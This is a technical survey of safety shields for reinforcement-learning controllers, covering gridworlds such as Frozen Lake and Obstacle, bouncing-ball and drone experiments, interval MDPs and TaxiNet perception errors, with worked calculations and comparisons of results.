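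One test used a corridor of five cells by three with slippery cells and a pit. With a limit of 0.1, a classical shield and a per-step shield each let through 2 per cent of the actions that a reward-seeking agent proposed. The new shield let through 20 per cent and reached the limit exactly. On a drone-delivery grid with a limit of 0.2, the classical shield allowed 21 per cent of the actions and the new one 66 per cent. The new shield needs more data, and on most models it took about 40,000 construction steps to come close to the best result. Another version learns during operation, but it may update only between runs, since updating at every step can let unsafe behaviour through, as Heck and colleagues show.

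This work keeps all four simplifications of grid domains: finitely many states, discrete time steps, known probabilities and full observation. If the ice has a backward slip that the model omits, a limit on total risk fails just as a limit per step does. Heck and colleagues write that combining their shields with methods that learn the model from data could give provable safety, but only if those methods come with formal guarantees that the model is accurate.

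### Ranges in place of exact probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace known probabilities with estimated ranges and also limit the total risk of a run. The agent starts with a risk allowance for the whole run, say 0.1. With each action, it declares how much allowance it would carry into each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice only if the average of these amounts, under the worst probabilities in the ranges, does not exceed the agent's remaining allowance. Each amount must also be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state.

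They prove that, on the model with ranges, every controller that follows these rules is safe and every safe controller can follow them. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues because the agent now has to provide more information. In the example with two states, it must announce before the random step which state gets the allowance, information that a shield lacks if it receives only the proposed actions.

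The backward slip is a harder problem, because no amount of data can prove that a transition doesn't exist. If a walker never slips backwards in 1,000 tries, the true probability may still be 0.001. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point this out and say the problem can be avoided if someone already knows either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability that every possible transition must have.

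With an assumed minimum probability of 0.01, the second option would require 299 tries of one action in one Frozen Lake cell, all without a backward slip, to rule that slip out with 95 per cent confidence. To rule it out with the same confidence for all 256 combinations of cell and action on the large map at once, each combination would need about 850 tries, which makes over 200,000 moves. This is easy in a simulator, but on real ice many of the tries would have to take place beside a hole. If the true probability of a backward slip were 0.005, below the assumed minimum, the guarantee would no longer apply.

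The experiments include a 15-by-15 grid with bombs, where actions have an unintended result with probability 0.1. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout. In a slippery version of Pacman, however, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement, so there was no shield to test. Each measured safety level comes from only 15 test runs, with results averaged over three repetitions of the training. That is enough to detect a badly failing shield but not to distinguish 90 per cent safety from 95, and the guarantee rests on the proofs rather than on these measurements.

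The theory goes a little further than the experiments, covering systems with infinitely many states, provided that a finite model captures everything relevant to safety. It still assumes discrete steps and full knowledge of the safety-relevant state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues conclude that their shields guarantee safety, with high confidence, in "unknown MDPs". This conclusion applies to a physical machine only if an MDP of the assumed kind describes it.

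### Shields from old records

For many machines, the only data are a log of what an earlier controller did. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) computes a shield from such a log and uses it while learning a better controller from the same data. The learning methods it builds on are meant to produce a controller that is, with high probability, at least about as good as the old one, but if the old one was unsafe, the new one may also be unsafe.

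Their method turns the log into a range for each probability. The half-width of the range is

√( ln(2/δ′) / 2N ),

where N is the number of times the log contains that action in that cell, and δ′ is the permitted chance of error for a single range. Their Frozen Lake has 64 cells, so there are at most 768 transitions to estimate. Dividing their overall error of 0.1 among these gives a half-width of 0.22 for N = 100. A slip probability estimated at one third could then be anything from 0.11 to 0.55. To get the half-width down to 0.01, the log would need about 48,000 records of each action in each cell.

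The shield uses the same recursion as before but takes the worst probabilities within the ranges. In the experiment, the old controller was an equal mixture of random moves and a simple rule of going down or right. The threshold was 0.2, and a fall earned a negative reward. Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times with logs of various sizes.

With small logs, neither the shielded nor the unshielded methods reached the goal, but the shielded ones learned to stay out of the holes while the unshielded ones took unsafe actions. With large logs, the shielded methods did at least as well as the others. Shielding helped most on a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states, where the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size.

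This is good evidence that a shield helps when data are scarce, but weaker evidence about how often the walker falls, because Galesloot and colleagues judge safety by average reward. A negative average proves that a controller sometimes fails, but the walker can fall fairly often and still average a positive reward if it reaches the goal often enough. Their shield also works per step, ignoring past risks to keep the computation manageable, so it has the same gap as the shield on the small map.

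They also found that, on some benchmarks, the old controller with the shield applied did worse with a large log than with a small one. More data narrows the ranges, so the worst case looks less bad and more actions pass a fixed threshold. A threshold that suits a short log can therefore be too lax for a long one.

Like the shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, this method replaces known probabilities with estimates but keeps the finite grid, the discrete steps and the exact position. Galesloot and colleagues present it as a way to do without a ready-made safety model, which they call "generally unrealistic to assume". For a real machine, the method removes the need to know the transition probabilities, but someone still has to list every transition that can occur. If that list omits backward slips, their probability range is exactly zero, however long the log. Galesloot and colleagues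 add that badly calibrated ranges may fail to reveal real risks.

### A model generated from the game

Even when someone knows all the rules, writing them down as a formal model takes expertise and is easy to get wrong. A shield computed from a faulty model protects against the wrong dangers. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* automates this step for MiniGrid. Its extension, MiniGridSafe, adds slippery tiles, actions that may repeat, and other agents. One command translates an environment into the language of PRISM, a widely used model checker, and a second tool computes the shield from that translation. The environment and the model agree because the same definition produces both.

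The researchers tested this on a slippery path along a cliff, where the agent slides in the direction of the tile's tilt with probability 0.1. They trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and without a shield, five times each. Both shields kept the agent at a distance from the lava and led to high rewards early in training, with only a few falls. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, so its reward was a poor measure of its safety, as in the Racetrack experiments.

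In another test, an opponent patrols the grid on a fixed route, but the shield's model allows it to make whatever move is worst for the agent. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to evade the opponent. This worst-case approach doesn't require the probabilities of the opponent's moves, so it could be useful for modelling other road users, but it still requires a complete list of the moves the opponent can make.

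Otherwise the toolchain keeps all four simplifications. It also stores every state individually, which restricts it to small models. The researchers call building faithful models "a formidable challenge" and plan automatic translation for robotics simulators such as Isaac Lab. That would guarantee that the shield's model matches the simulator. Whether the simulator matches a real robot would still have to be shown, because the robot's surroundings have no source code to translate.

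For environments outside MiniGridSafe, users have to write their own model and a function that converts the controller's input into a state of that model. On Frozen Lake, this function only has to read the cell number. Other researchers have built shields for states that the controller can't observe and for continuous motion, where the function has to round positions and speeds to the nearest cell.

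## The bouncing ball: laying a grid over continuous motion

Racetrack and Frozen Lake are defined on a grid, with no continuous motion underneath. Researchers can also start from equations of motion and lay a grid over the possible positions and speeds, so that each cell stands for all the positions and speeds inside it. Smaller cells changed the Racetrack road itself, but here they leave the equations unchanged and only describe the motion more accurately. A calculation on the cells can prove something about the continuous motion if the grid is a sound abstraction.

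### Judging a whole cell

A grid is sound if, whenever some state in cell C can reach some state in cell C′ in one step under action a, the grid contains a transition from C to C′ under a. It may also contain transitions that never occur in the continuous system.

Suppose a car brakes at 1 m/s² in front of a wall, and each grid cell covers 1 m of distance and 1 m/s of speed. At speed v, the car needs v²/2 metres to stop. One cell holds all cars that are 10 to 11 m from the wall and travel at 4 to 5 m/s. These cars need between 8 and 12.5 m to stop, so some stop in time and others hit the wall.

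An engineer who checks only the midpoint of this cell will wrongly classify the whole cell as safe. A car at the midpoint, 10.5 m from the wall and travelling at 4.5 m/s, can stop in 10.125 m. But a car in the same cell that is 10 m away and travelling at almost 5 m/s will hit the wall at about 2.2 m/s, even under full braking. Checking the cell's worst state avoids this error.

The worst-case rule rejects every state in that cell, even though the car could still brake in time from about 58 per cent of them. More safe states are rejected when an algorithm works from cell to cell, because at each step it again assumes that the car is in the worst state of the cell it has reached. With one decision per second, such an algorithm accepts a speed of 4 to 5 m/s only if the car is at least 15 m from the wall. (This figure and the others in the example are original calculations.) A car at exactly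 4 m/s therefore has to slow down about 7 m earlier than necessary, and a shield built on this grid would block any other action in that stretch.

Even this result requires a separate state for a stopped car. Without one, a stationary car shares a cell with cars that move at up to 1 m/s. The algorithm then has to treat the car as still moving forward however long it brakes, so it rejects every cell, even those far from the wall.

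Making the cells a tenth as large in each direction reduces the 15 m to 8.5 m for a car at 4 m/s, but requires 100 times as many cells. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 cells per axis, two variables (position and speed) need 10,000 cells, four need 100 million and eight need 10¹⁶.

If the grid is sound and no path through its cells leads to a crash, no continuous motion does either. But a path through the cells to the goal doesn't prove that the car can get there, because the path may combine steps that no single car could take in sequence.

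### A ball that must not stop

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. The ball starts at rest between 7 and 10 m above the ground and keeps a random 85 to 97 per cent of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds the player chooses whether to hit it downwards, which only works if the ball is at least 4 m above the ground. The ball is dead once it is within 1 cm of the ground and moving at no more than 1 m/s.

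The bouncing ball is a hybrid system because its smooth flight alternates with sudden jumps in velocity. As in Racetrack, the decisive mistake can come well before the failure. A ball that keeps 85 per cent of its speed regains only 72 per cent of its height, so after a fall from 7 m it may rise to 5.1 m and then to 3.7 m, which is too low for the player to reach. Brorholt and colleagues first trained a controller with a penalty of 1 for each hit and 1,000 for a dead ball. The controller hit the ball about 48 times in two minutes but was still unsafe.

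They then computed a shield on a grid of heights and velocities. Unlike the Frozen Lake shields, it uses no probabilities. A cell is safe if it contains no dead state and has at least one action that can lead only to safe cells. The shield permits exactly those actions. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a strategy that is safe on the cells is also safe for the continuous ball.

The proof requires a complete list of transitions between cells. An algorithm can compute this list exactly for the ball, though it may be very slow, and for many other hybrid systems no algorithm can settle every case. One workaround is to use JuliaReach, a reachability analysis tool, to compute a region guaranteed to contain every state the ball can reach, along with some it can't. Another is to place evenly spaced sample points in each cell, simulate each for 0.1 seconds, and record the cells where they land. For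 random bounces, the researchers simulated the worst case, which is the greatest loss of speed.

They tested the sampled shields with an agent that chose its actions at random, because a trained agent might seldom try anything dangerous.

| Cells | Source of the transitions | Computing time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 million | 4 samples per cell | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.9 million | 16 samples per cell | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
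| 3.6 million | 16 samples per cell | 19 min | No unsafe run |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | No proof for the starting state |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

### What the samples can miss

The last shield in the table comes with a proof about the equations of motion, but the sampled shields don't, because the list omits any real transitions that start between the sample points. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only statistical safety.

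They report a million test runs per shield. A million runs without a failure put the failure probability below about 1 in 200,000 with 99 per cent confidence. Their table gives a stricter limit for the ball, 1 in a million, which would take about five million runs. The test runs are strong evidence about a random agent in this simulator, but a different agent might more often visit parts of the grid that the random agent rarely reached.

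Another of their examples, a converter that raises the voltage of a direct current, shows that a shield can pass a test without failures even when its list of transitions is incomplete. On the coarsest grid, a shield computed from two sample points per axis had no failures. With three or four points per axis, the same grid yielded no safe strategy from the starting state, so the first shield's list must have been missing transitions. These may have been harmless, since a coarse grid also rejects safe behaviour, but the test could not show whether they were. On finer grids, the conflict between these results disappeared.

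For the ball, the researchers also measured how many transitions the samples missed. Three points per axis captured over 99 per cent of the moves from randomly chosen states. A two-minute run has 1,200 decisions, so at 99 per cent the list would miss about a dozen of its moves. The shields still worked, which suggests that a missed cell usually has a neighbour on the list that is classified the same way. The best evidence for the sampled shield is that it largely agrees with the one from JuliaReach, which is slightly more cautious. But this check is possible only where someone has already done the 41-hour calculation.

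Even the JuliaReach proof would not cover a worn ball that sometimes kept only 80 per cent of its speed.

### Changing the coordinates

Much of the abstraction error comes from the shape of the cells. A flying ball follows a curve through the plane of height and velocity, so it cuts across rectangular cells at an angle and each cell leads to several others. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, replace height by mechanical energy, which for each kilogram of the ball is

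E = 9.81 · p + v²/2,

where p is the height and v the velocity. Energy stays constant in flight, so the ball remains in the same energy band until it bounces or the player hits it. Energy also settles whether the ball can still rise to 4 m, which requires E to be at least 9.81 × 4 ≈ 39.

The new grid needed 650 cells instead of 520,000, and the computation took 1.3 seconds instead of 19 minutes. The second coordinate also matters. Energy and height don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling, and the computation rejected every cell in a grid over those two.

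For a satellite that circles among obstacles, switching to angle and radius reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and made the shield less restrictive near the centre. Both changes of coordinates rely on knowing a quantity that the motion conserves. Brorholt and colleagues knew of no useful conserved quantity for a pole balanced on a cart, so they fitted a curve to a rough first shield, which only reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400.

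They prove that a shield from the new grid is safe in the original coordinates, again provided that the list of transitions is complete. Their software still builds that list by sampling. The proof also covers only the moments when the controller acts. If the satellite clips an obstacle between two decisions, the model records no collision, just as some versions of Racetrack let a car jump over a wall.

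*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) turned the method into a tool that works on any model written for Uppaal, an established verification program. The tool computed a shield for the ball on 1.43 million cells in 218 seconds. It then merged neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions into 2,972 regions, which makes the shield small enough for an embedded chip.

Automating the method made it less rigorous. In 2023 the researchers identified the worst bounce by hand, but the tool draws random outcomes from the simulator, and for the ball it draws only one per sample point. Brorholt and colleagues warn that this can miss corner cases. They found no unsafe run in 10,000, which limits the failure probability to about 1 in 1,900. The user also has to decide what happens at the edge of the grid. In the main test, a ball that left the grid counted as safe, which is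 reasonable for a ball moving too fast, but the user has to make that judgement because the tool doesn't calculate it.

### Bounds for a finished neural network

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) compute an upper bound on the probability that a controller fails, without restricting its actions as a shield does. Their controllers are neural networks that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Within a single cell, the network may hit the ball with probability 0.3 in one part and 0.9 in another.

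Bacci and Parker's method first finds the lowest and highest probability of each action anywhere in a region. It does this with an optimisation technique that represents the network exactly and then bounds the conversion of its outputs into probabilities. The method also computes a region that contains every possible next state. Together these form an interval MDP, in which each transition probability can lie anywhere within a range. Model checking then assumes the worst value in each range and the worst part of each region at every step. Bacci and Parker prove that the result is at least as high as the true probability of failure within a given number of steps.

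Small uncertainties add up quickly over many steps. Suppose that a car crashes whenever it fails to brake, and that the network brakes with probability 0.99 in most of a region but only 0.9 in one corner. Over 20 steps, a car that stays out of the corner crashes with probability 0.18. The interval MDP's worst case places the car in the corner at every step, which gives 0.88. To limit this effect, the method keeps splitting regions until the probabilities within each one differ by no more than a set amount (0.1 for the ball).

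Bacci and Parker's ball starts between 5 and 9 m up, rising or falling at no more than 1 m/s, and loses a fixed 10 per cent of its energy at each bounce. The upper bound on its probability of failing within 20 steps was 0.63 with rectangular regions and zero with octagons, which can follow the relation between height and velocity more closely. The true probability is therefore zero, and the entire 0.63 was abstraction error. The bound for rectangles fell to 0.006 when Bacci and Parker stopped merging regions into larger ones that contained them, but the computing time rose from 30 to 91 minutes.

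The harder problems had no such clean result to compare with. For a car that follows another car, the bounds over seven steps ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the shape of the regions and how finely the method split them. For an inverted pendulum, the bound over six steps was 0.057. Those were typically the most steps the method could handle in three hours. Even the lowest bound for the car allows a crash probability of about 3 per cent in seven decisions, which would be unacceptable on a road, and the analysis can't determine whether the true figure is 3 per cent or zero.

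Even so, the guarantee covers every starting state in the region and every path from there, which sampling can't do. Bacci and Parker prove it for 20 decisions, assuming that the equations of motion are exact and that the network receives the true state. The tests of the sampled shields cover 1,200 decisions per run, but without proof.

*Generating probabilistic safety guarantees for neural network controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) traces the error in such bounds to two sources. If a network picks different actions in different parts of a cell, the calculation has to assume the worst of those actions throughout the cell. It also has to assume that every state in the cell moves to the worst cell that any of them can reach. The paper illustrates this with a continuous problem similar to Frozen Lake, a square 20 units wide with a pit in the middle, where the agent moves as intended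 70 per cent of the time. For the same network, a coarse grid gave far higher probabilities of falling in than a fine one.

To address the first error, they split a cell only if the network's choice varies within it. Cells are then small along the lines where the network switches from one action to another, and can be large elsewhere. Katz and colleagues developed the method for aircraft collision avoidance.

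### More than a few variables

The number of probability ranges in an interval MDP becomes unmanageable before the number of cells does, because the MDP may need a range for every pair of cells. A million cells can require 10¹² ranges for each action. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) avoids this when the random disturbances along different axes are independent. Its method stores separate ranges for each axis and multiplies them when needed. With six axes of ten cells each, each cell in the full grid then needs 60 ranges per action instead of a million.

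This also makes the bounds tighter. On systems with six and seven variables, Mathiesen and colleagues computed controllers that reach their goal and avoid the obstacles with a guaranteed probability above 0.95, where existing tools returned only trivial bounds. Going from two variables to six or seven is a large advance, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the method needs a known model of the dynamics and the noise. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) reduces memory and computing time by assigning a fixed probability to a cluster of cells and assuming the worst cell within it, which keeps the abstraction sound.

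These methods run in advance, but a shield on a moving machine also has to respond in time and have a safe alternative whenever it blocks an action. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare earlier techniques on these requirements. Simple if-then rules are fast but may have no safe action to offer. A general-purpose solver can find one for the current step but can't guarantee one for later steps. Kim and colleagues describe the time needed to compute the alternative as an open problem.

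### Shields without a grid

Recent work on continuous control often drops the grid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts from a simple backup controller and a set of states in which this controller can keep the system indefinitely. Before each action, a shield predicts what would happen if the learned controller acted once and the backup controller then took over. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns from data and gives each forecast an error range. The shield allows the action only if the whole error range avoids unsafe states and ends inside the backup controller's set.

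The amount of computation this check needs doesn't depend on a number of cells. Across ten simulated tasks, the shielded controllers had no safety violations at the end of training, although some occurred early, before the model was accurate. The proven lower bounds on safety were between 0.90 and 0.99 per run. They hold only if the error ranges are correct, the predictions roughly follow a bell curve, and someone supplies a backup controller with a verified safe set.

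The last condition was the bottleneck. One task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables that is supposed to hop forward. The safe set around its upright position was so small that the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright and collected the full survival reward of 1,000, but the learned controller never acted. Goodall and Belardinelli call verifying large enough safe sets for such systems an open challenge. They also derived the backup controller from the simulator's own dynamics, which nobody has for a physical robot.

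Finite models recur in this work. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) learns safe sets from data for continuous systems, but its shield rounds the current state to a lattice point to look up the permitted actions. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) prove their strongest guarantees for systems with finitely many states. Their deep learning version is safe only if its learned model is correctly calibrated.

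A shield of this kind has flown on a real drone. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network while it steered a small quadcopter through a narrowing canyon in their laboratory. Their model of the drone has six variables, three for position and three for velocity. Before each action, the shield computes all the states the drone could reach under air disturbances of a given size. It represents them as zonotopes, symmetric many-sided shapes that a computer can process quickly. If the drone could hit a wall or become unable to return, a conventional controller takes over.

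The experiment measured how much the shield's caution restricted the network. Inside the canyon, the shield accepted on average 25 per cent of the network's actions when it assumed fixed worst-case disturbances, and 63 per cent when it learned the likely range of disturbances during the flight.

The second shield gains this freedom by allowing for a smaller range of disturbances, which extends three standard deviations to either side of the predicted average. Even if the disturbances follow a bell curve as predicted, each component leaves the range 0.27 per cent of the time, or about once every seven seconds at the drone's 50 steps per second. Leaving the range doesn't necessarily cause a collision, but the safety calculation doesn't cover it. Hadjiloizou and colleagues add that the method doesn't handle a sudden push, and that simplifying the drone's dynamics to linear equations can invalidate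 the guarantees unless the limits on its motion allow for the error. They made five flights with each version, which is enough to compare how many actions the shields block but far too few to estimate a crash rate. A motion-capture system in the laboratory supplied the drone's exact position and velocity, which a drone in a real canyon would have to estimate from its own sensors.

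## Obstacle, Refuel and TaxiNet: safety when the state is hidden

The shields on Frozen Lake look up the walker's exact cell, and the drone in the canyon got its position from a motion-capture system. Many machines don't have such exact information about their position. In the gridworld Obstacle, an agent has to cross a maze of traps without knowing which cell it started in. Each move takes it one cell or, if it slips, two. It can sense only whether its current cell is a trap, the exit or neither, so it can't detect a trap until it is in one.

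A shield for this agent has to work out where the agent might be before it can rate any action.

### Updating a belief

If the probabilities are known, the shield can maintain a belief. After each action a and reading o, it computes a weight for every state s′:

w(s′) = Z(o, s′) · Σ P(s, a, s′) · b(s), summed over all states s,

where b(s) is the old belief, P(s, a, s′) is the transition probability, and Z(o, s′) is the probability of getting reading o in state s′. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the new belief.

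Suppose a robot stands still in one of two cells, each with probability 0.5. A certain sensor reading occurs with probability 0.8 in cell 1 and 0.3 in cell 2. After one such reading, the probability that the robot is in cell 1 rises to (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73. After ten in a row, this probability exceeds 0.9999.

The update treats the errors in successive readings as independent. But if dirt on the lens causes the errors, ten readings may give little more information than one.

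### Keeping only the possible states

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield that needs no probabilities. The shield tracks the support of the belief, the set of states with probability above zero. After each action and reading, it updates the set to include every state that the agent could have reached from the old set and that could have produced the reading.

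The shield permits an action only if every set of possible states that might result belongs to the winning region, a collection of sets from which some policy is certain to avoid all bad states and reaches the goal with probability 1. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) gives the algorithm for finding this region. Whether a set is winning depends only on which transitions and readings are possible, not on how likely they are. The shield is therefore the same whether the agent slips 10 or 40 per cent of the time, and no one has to estimate the slip rate.

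As on Frozen Lake, someone still has to list the possible transitions and sensor readings. This shield would also fail if the list of transitions omitted a backward slip. If the sensor produces a reading that the model rules out for the agent's true state, the shield removes the true state from its set.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six gridworlds, including Obstacle, with 37 states, and Refuel, with 270. In Refuel, a rover crosses a grid, avoids an obstacle on the diagonal and has to recharge at stations before its battery runs out. It gets only noisy information about its position and battery. Averaged over the six grids, an agent without a shield broke the safety rules in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while a shielded agent never did. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random reached the exit after about 47 steps with the shield, but crashed after about 12 without it.

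A shield that ignores probabilities is cautious even about unlikely events. In Refuel, the shield sends the rover back to recharge whenever it could run out of energy on the way. When episodes were very short, the shielded rover never reached the goal, while an unshielded one often got there in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery. In the example with two cells, the set still contains both cells after ten identical readings, so the shield keeps blocking any action that is safe only in cell 1.

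The number of sets also grows exponentially with the number of states. Obstacle's 37 states form 137 billion sets, though only a fraction of them can occur. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) handles large models by computing the winning region in factors. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the Obstacle and Refuel maps into quadrants and computes a shield for each one, treating the cells just across the border as end points. If the agent might be in either of two quadrants, both shields must permit an action before the agent can take it. The paper proves that the combined shield keeps the agent out of every bad state.

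Dividing the shield cut the computing time on a ten-by-ten Obstacle grid from 598 to 55 seconds. It also produced shields for a 20-by-20 Obstacle grid and a Refuel grid with 4,609 states, where computing a single shield had taken too long. The agents again had no violations. The largest model with a single shield had 10,368 states, and the largest counted model with a divided one had 49,235. That increase is smaller than the two orders of magnitude Carr and colleagues describe, although one more model was too large for them to count its states. They chose the divisions by hand to suit the symmetries of each map.

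### A camera on a taxiway

The Obstacle and Refuel models specify which readings each cell can produce, but nobody can write such a list for a camera. TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of the network's errors. They used 11,108 images with known positions, and sorted distances into five classes and headings into three. The aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 images. The network classified 67.5 per cent of these correctly, 30.4 per cent as turned to one side and 2.1 per cent as turned to the other.

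These shares became the probabilities of the readings in a small model with handwritten rules for how the aircraft moves. A model checker could then compute the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns by more than 35 degrees. This is a closed-loop result for a system that includes a large vision network, and the network's size does not affect the calculation.

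Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks the network's internal activity for patterns associated with errors and takes a new picture if it finds any. About 82 per cent of the images passed, and heading accuracy on those was 76 per cent, compared with 70 per cent on all images. With the guard, the computed risk also fell. Within two hours, they could compute confidence intervals for the risk only for runs of four steps.

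The analysis assumes the images are independent samples from a fixed mix of conditions. On a real taxiway, consecutive images have much the same lighting, so they are not independent. The Racetrack model has a similar fault, since real slides last longer than one step.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measured how much the light matters by dividing the images into bright and dark ones. Heading accuracy was 91 per cent on the bright images and 54 per cent on the dark ones. They then computed the risk of straying too far over 40 steps for an aircraft with at least a 0.9 probability of starting on the centre line and heading straight. The risk was at most 0.030 in bright light and at most 0.551 in the dark.

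With all the images pooled, the figure was 0.307. The pooled model in effect picks the lighting at random at every step, which is unrealistic for a taxiway. An engineer who relied on it would overestimate the risk tenfold in good light and badly underestimate it in poor light. Watson and colleagues can also bound the risk when bright and dark stretches follow each other in an unknown order. But each condition needs its own images, and the bound doesn't cover conditions that nobody photographed, such as rain on the lens.

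### Ranges for the perception errors

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use a table of this kind in a shield. Since the table comes from a limited number of images, they replace each probability in it with a confidence interval. The result is an interval POMDP, in which the probability of each reading can lie anywhere within a range. They assume the transition probabilities are known exactly.

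The method starts from an ordinary shield that lists the safe actions for each true state. Given a belief about the current state, an action's score is the total probability of the states in which that shield permits it. Because the probabilities of the readings are given as ranges, many beliefs are compatible with the same history. The new shield permits an action only if its score is at least a threshold β under every one of these beliefs.

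In their worked example, a system has two states and stays in whichever one it is in. The probability of state 1 is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor has two possible readings, o and its opposite, with these ranges:

| | Probability of o | Probability of the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| State 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

The two probabilities in each row have to add up to 1, which narrows the range for o to 0.7–0.9 in state 1 and 0.2–0.4 in state 2. Now the sensor produces o. The new probability of state 1 is lowest if every uncertain number takes its least favourable value:

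(0.4 · 0.7) / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54.

With the most favourable values it is

(0.6 · 0.9) / (0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.2) = 27/31 ≈ 0.87.

Suppose that an action is safe only in state 1 and that β is 0.6. The interval shield blocks the action because 0.54 is too low. A shield that took the middle of each range would arrive at 0.73, as in the earlier example with two cells, and permit it. If the sensor produces o a second time, the lowest value rises to 0.67 and the interval shield permits the action too. The support-based shield still blocks it, since state 2 remains possible. (The figures of 0.73 and 0.67 are original calculations.)

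In larger models, the exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute, so Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a simpler shape defined only by the lowest and highest probability of each state. Like a sound grid, this shape includes every belief that can occur and some that can't, so the shield blocks more actions than necessary.

### Five shields on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal call this shield Envelope and compare it with the support-based shield and three others. The observation-only shield uses only the latest reading. The single-belief shield tracks one belief, computed from the best estimates. Forward sampling tracks up to 500 beliefs drawn from the possible ones, which takes less computation than Envelope but can miss the worst case.

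The four benchmarks are TaxiNet, Obstacle, Refuel and CartPole. TaxiNet uses perception errors from the Boeing images. The versions of Obstacle and Refuel are slightly larger and have invented errors. In CartPole, a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. This problem has four continuous variables, and Scarbro and Mangal divide each into three bins, which makes 81 states plus one for failure.

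Each combination was run 200 times with a trained neural controller. A run fails if it reaches an unsafe state, and it gets stuck if the shield blocks every action. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed, followed by the percentage that got stuck. Shields with a threshold were tested at nine values from 0.5 to 0.95, and the table shows the results for the value with the fewest failures. In these runs, the perception errors are random within their ranges.

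| | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States / possible readings | 16 / 16 | 50 / 3 | 82 / 82 | 344 / 29 |
| Steps per run | 20 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | infeasible | infeasible |
| Forward sampling | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Observation only | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
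| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | infeasible |

Scarbro and Mangal also searched the ranges for the errors that would cause the most failures. On TaxiNet, Envelope failed in 27 per cent of runs and got stuck in 34.5 per cent, compared with 34.5 and 22 per cent for forward sampling and 37.5 and 14 per cent for the single belief. On Obstacle, Envelope failed in 7.5 per cent and got stuck in 78.5 per cent, compared with 8.5 and 79 per cent for forward sampling and 12 and 56.5 per cent for the single belief. The other two shields got stuck in over 90 per cent of runs on both benchmarks and failed in the rest. On CartPole, no shield got stuck, and none failed in more than 3 per cent of runs. On Refuel, neither the single belief nor forward sampling failed, but the single belief got stuck in 58.5 per cent of runs and forward sampling in 89 per cent. The observation-only shield failed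 in 0.5 per cent of Refuel runs and got stuck in 94.5 per cent.

Where Envelope could run, the search looked for errors that were bad for Envelope, and the other shields were tested on those same errors. This test may be harder on Envelope than on the others.

The support-based shield has no winning region on TaxiNet, probably because of the network's errors. According to the error table, the network places the aircraft in the centre in 38 per cent of the images taken at the far left of the taxiway and 24 per cent of those taken at the far right. A reading of "centre" therefore rules out neither edge, and the two edges call for opposite steering. A belief can still favour one position over the other because it includes probabilities, but this shield tracks only the set of possible positions.

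Getting stuck is worse for some machines than for others. An aircraft with no permitted steering action can brake and wait on the taxiway, at least for a while, but a pole balanced on a cart will fall over.

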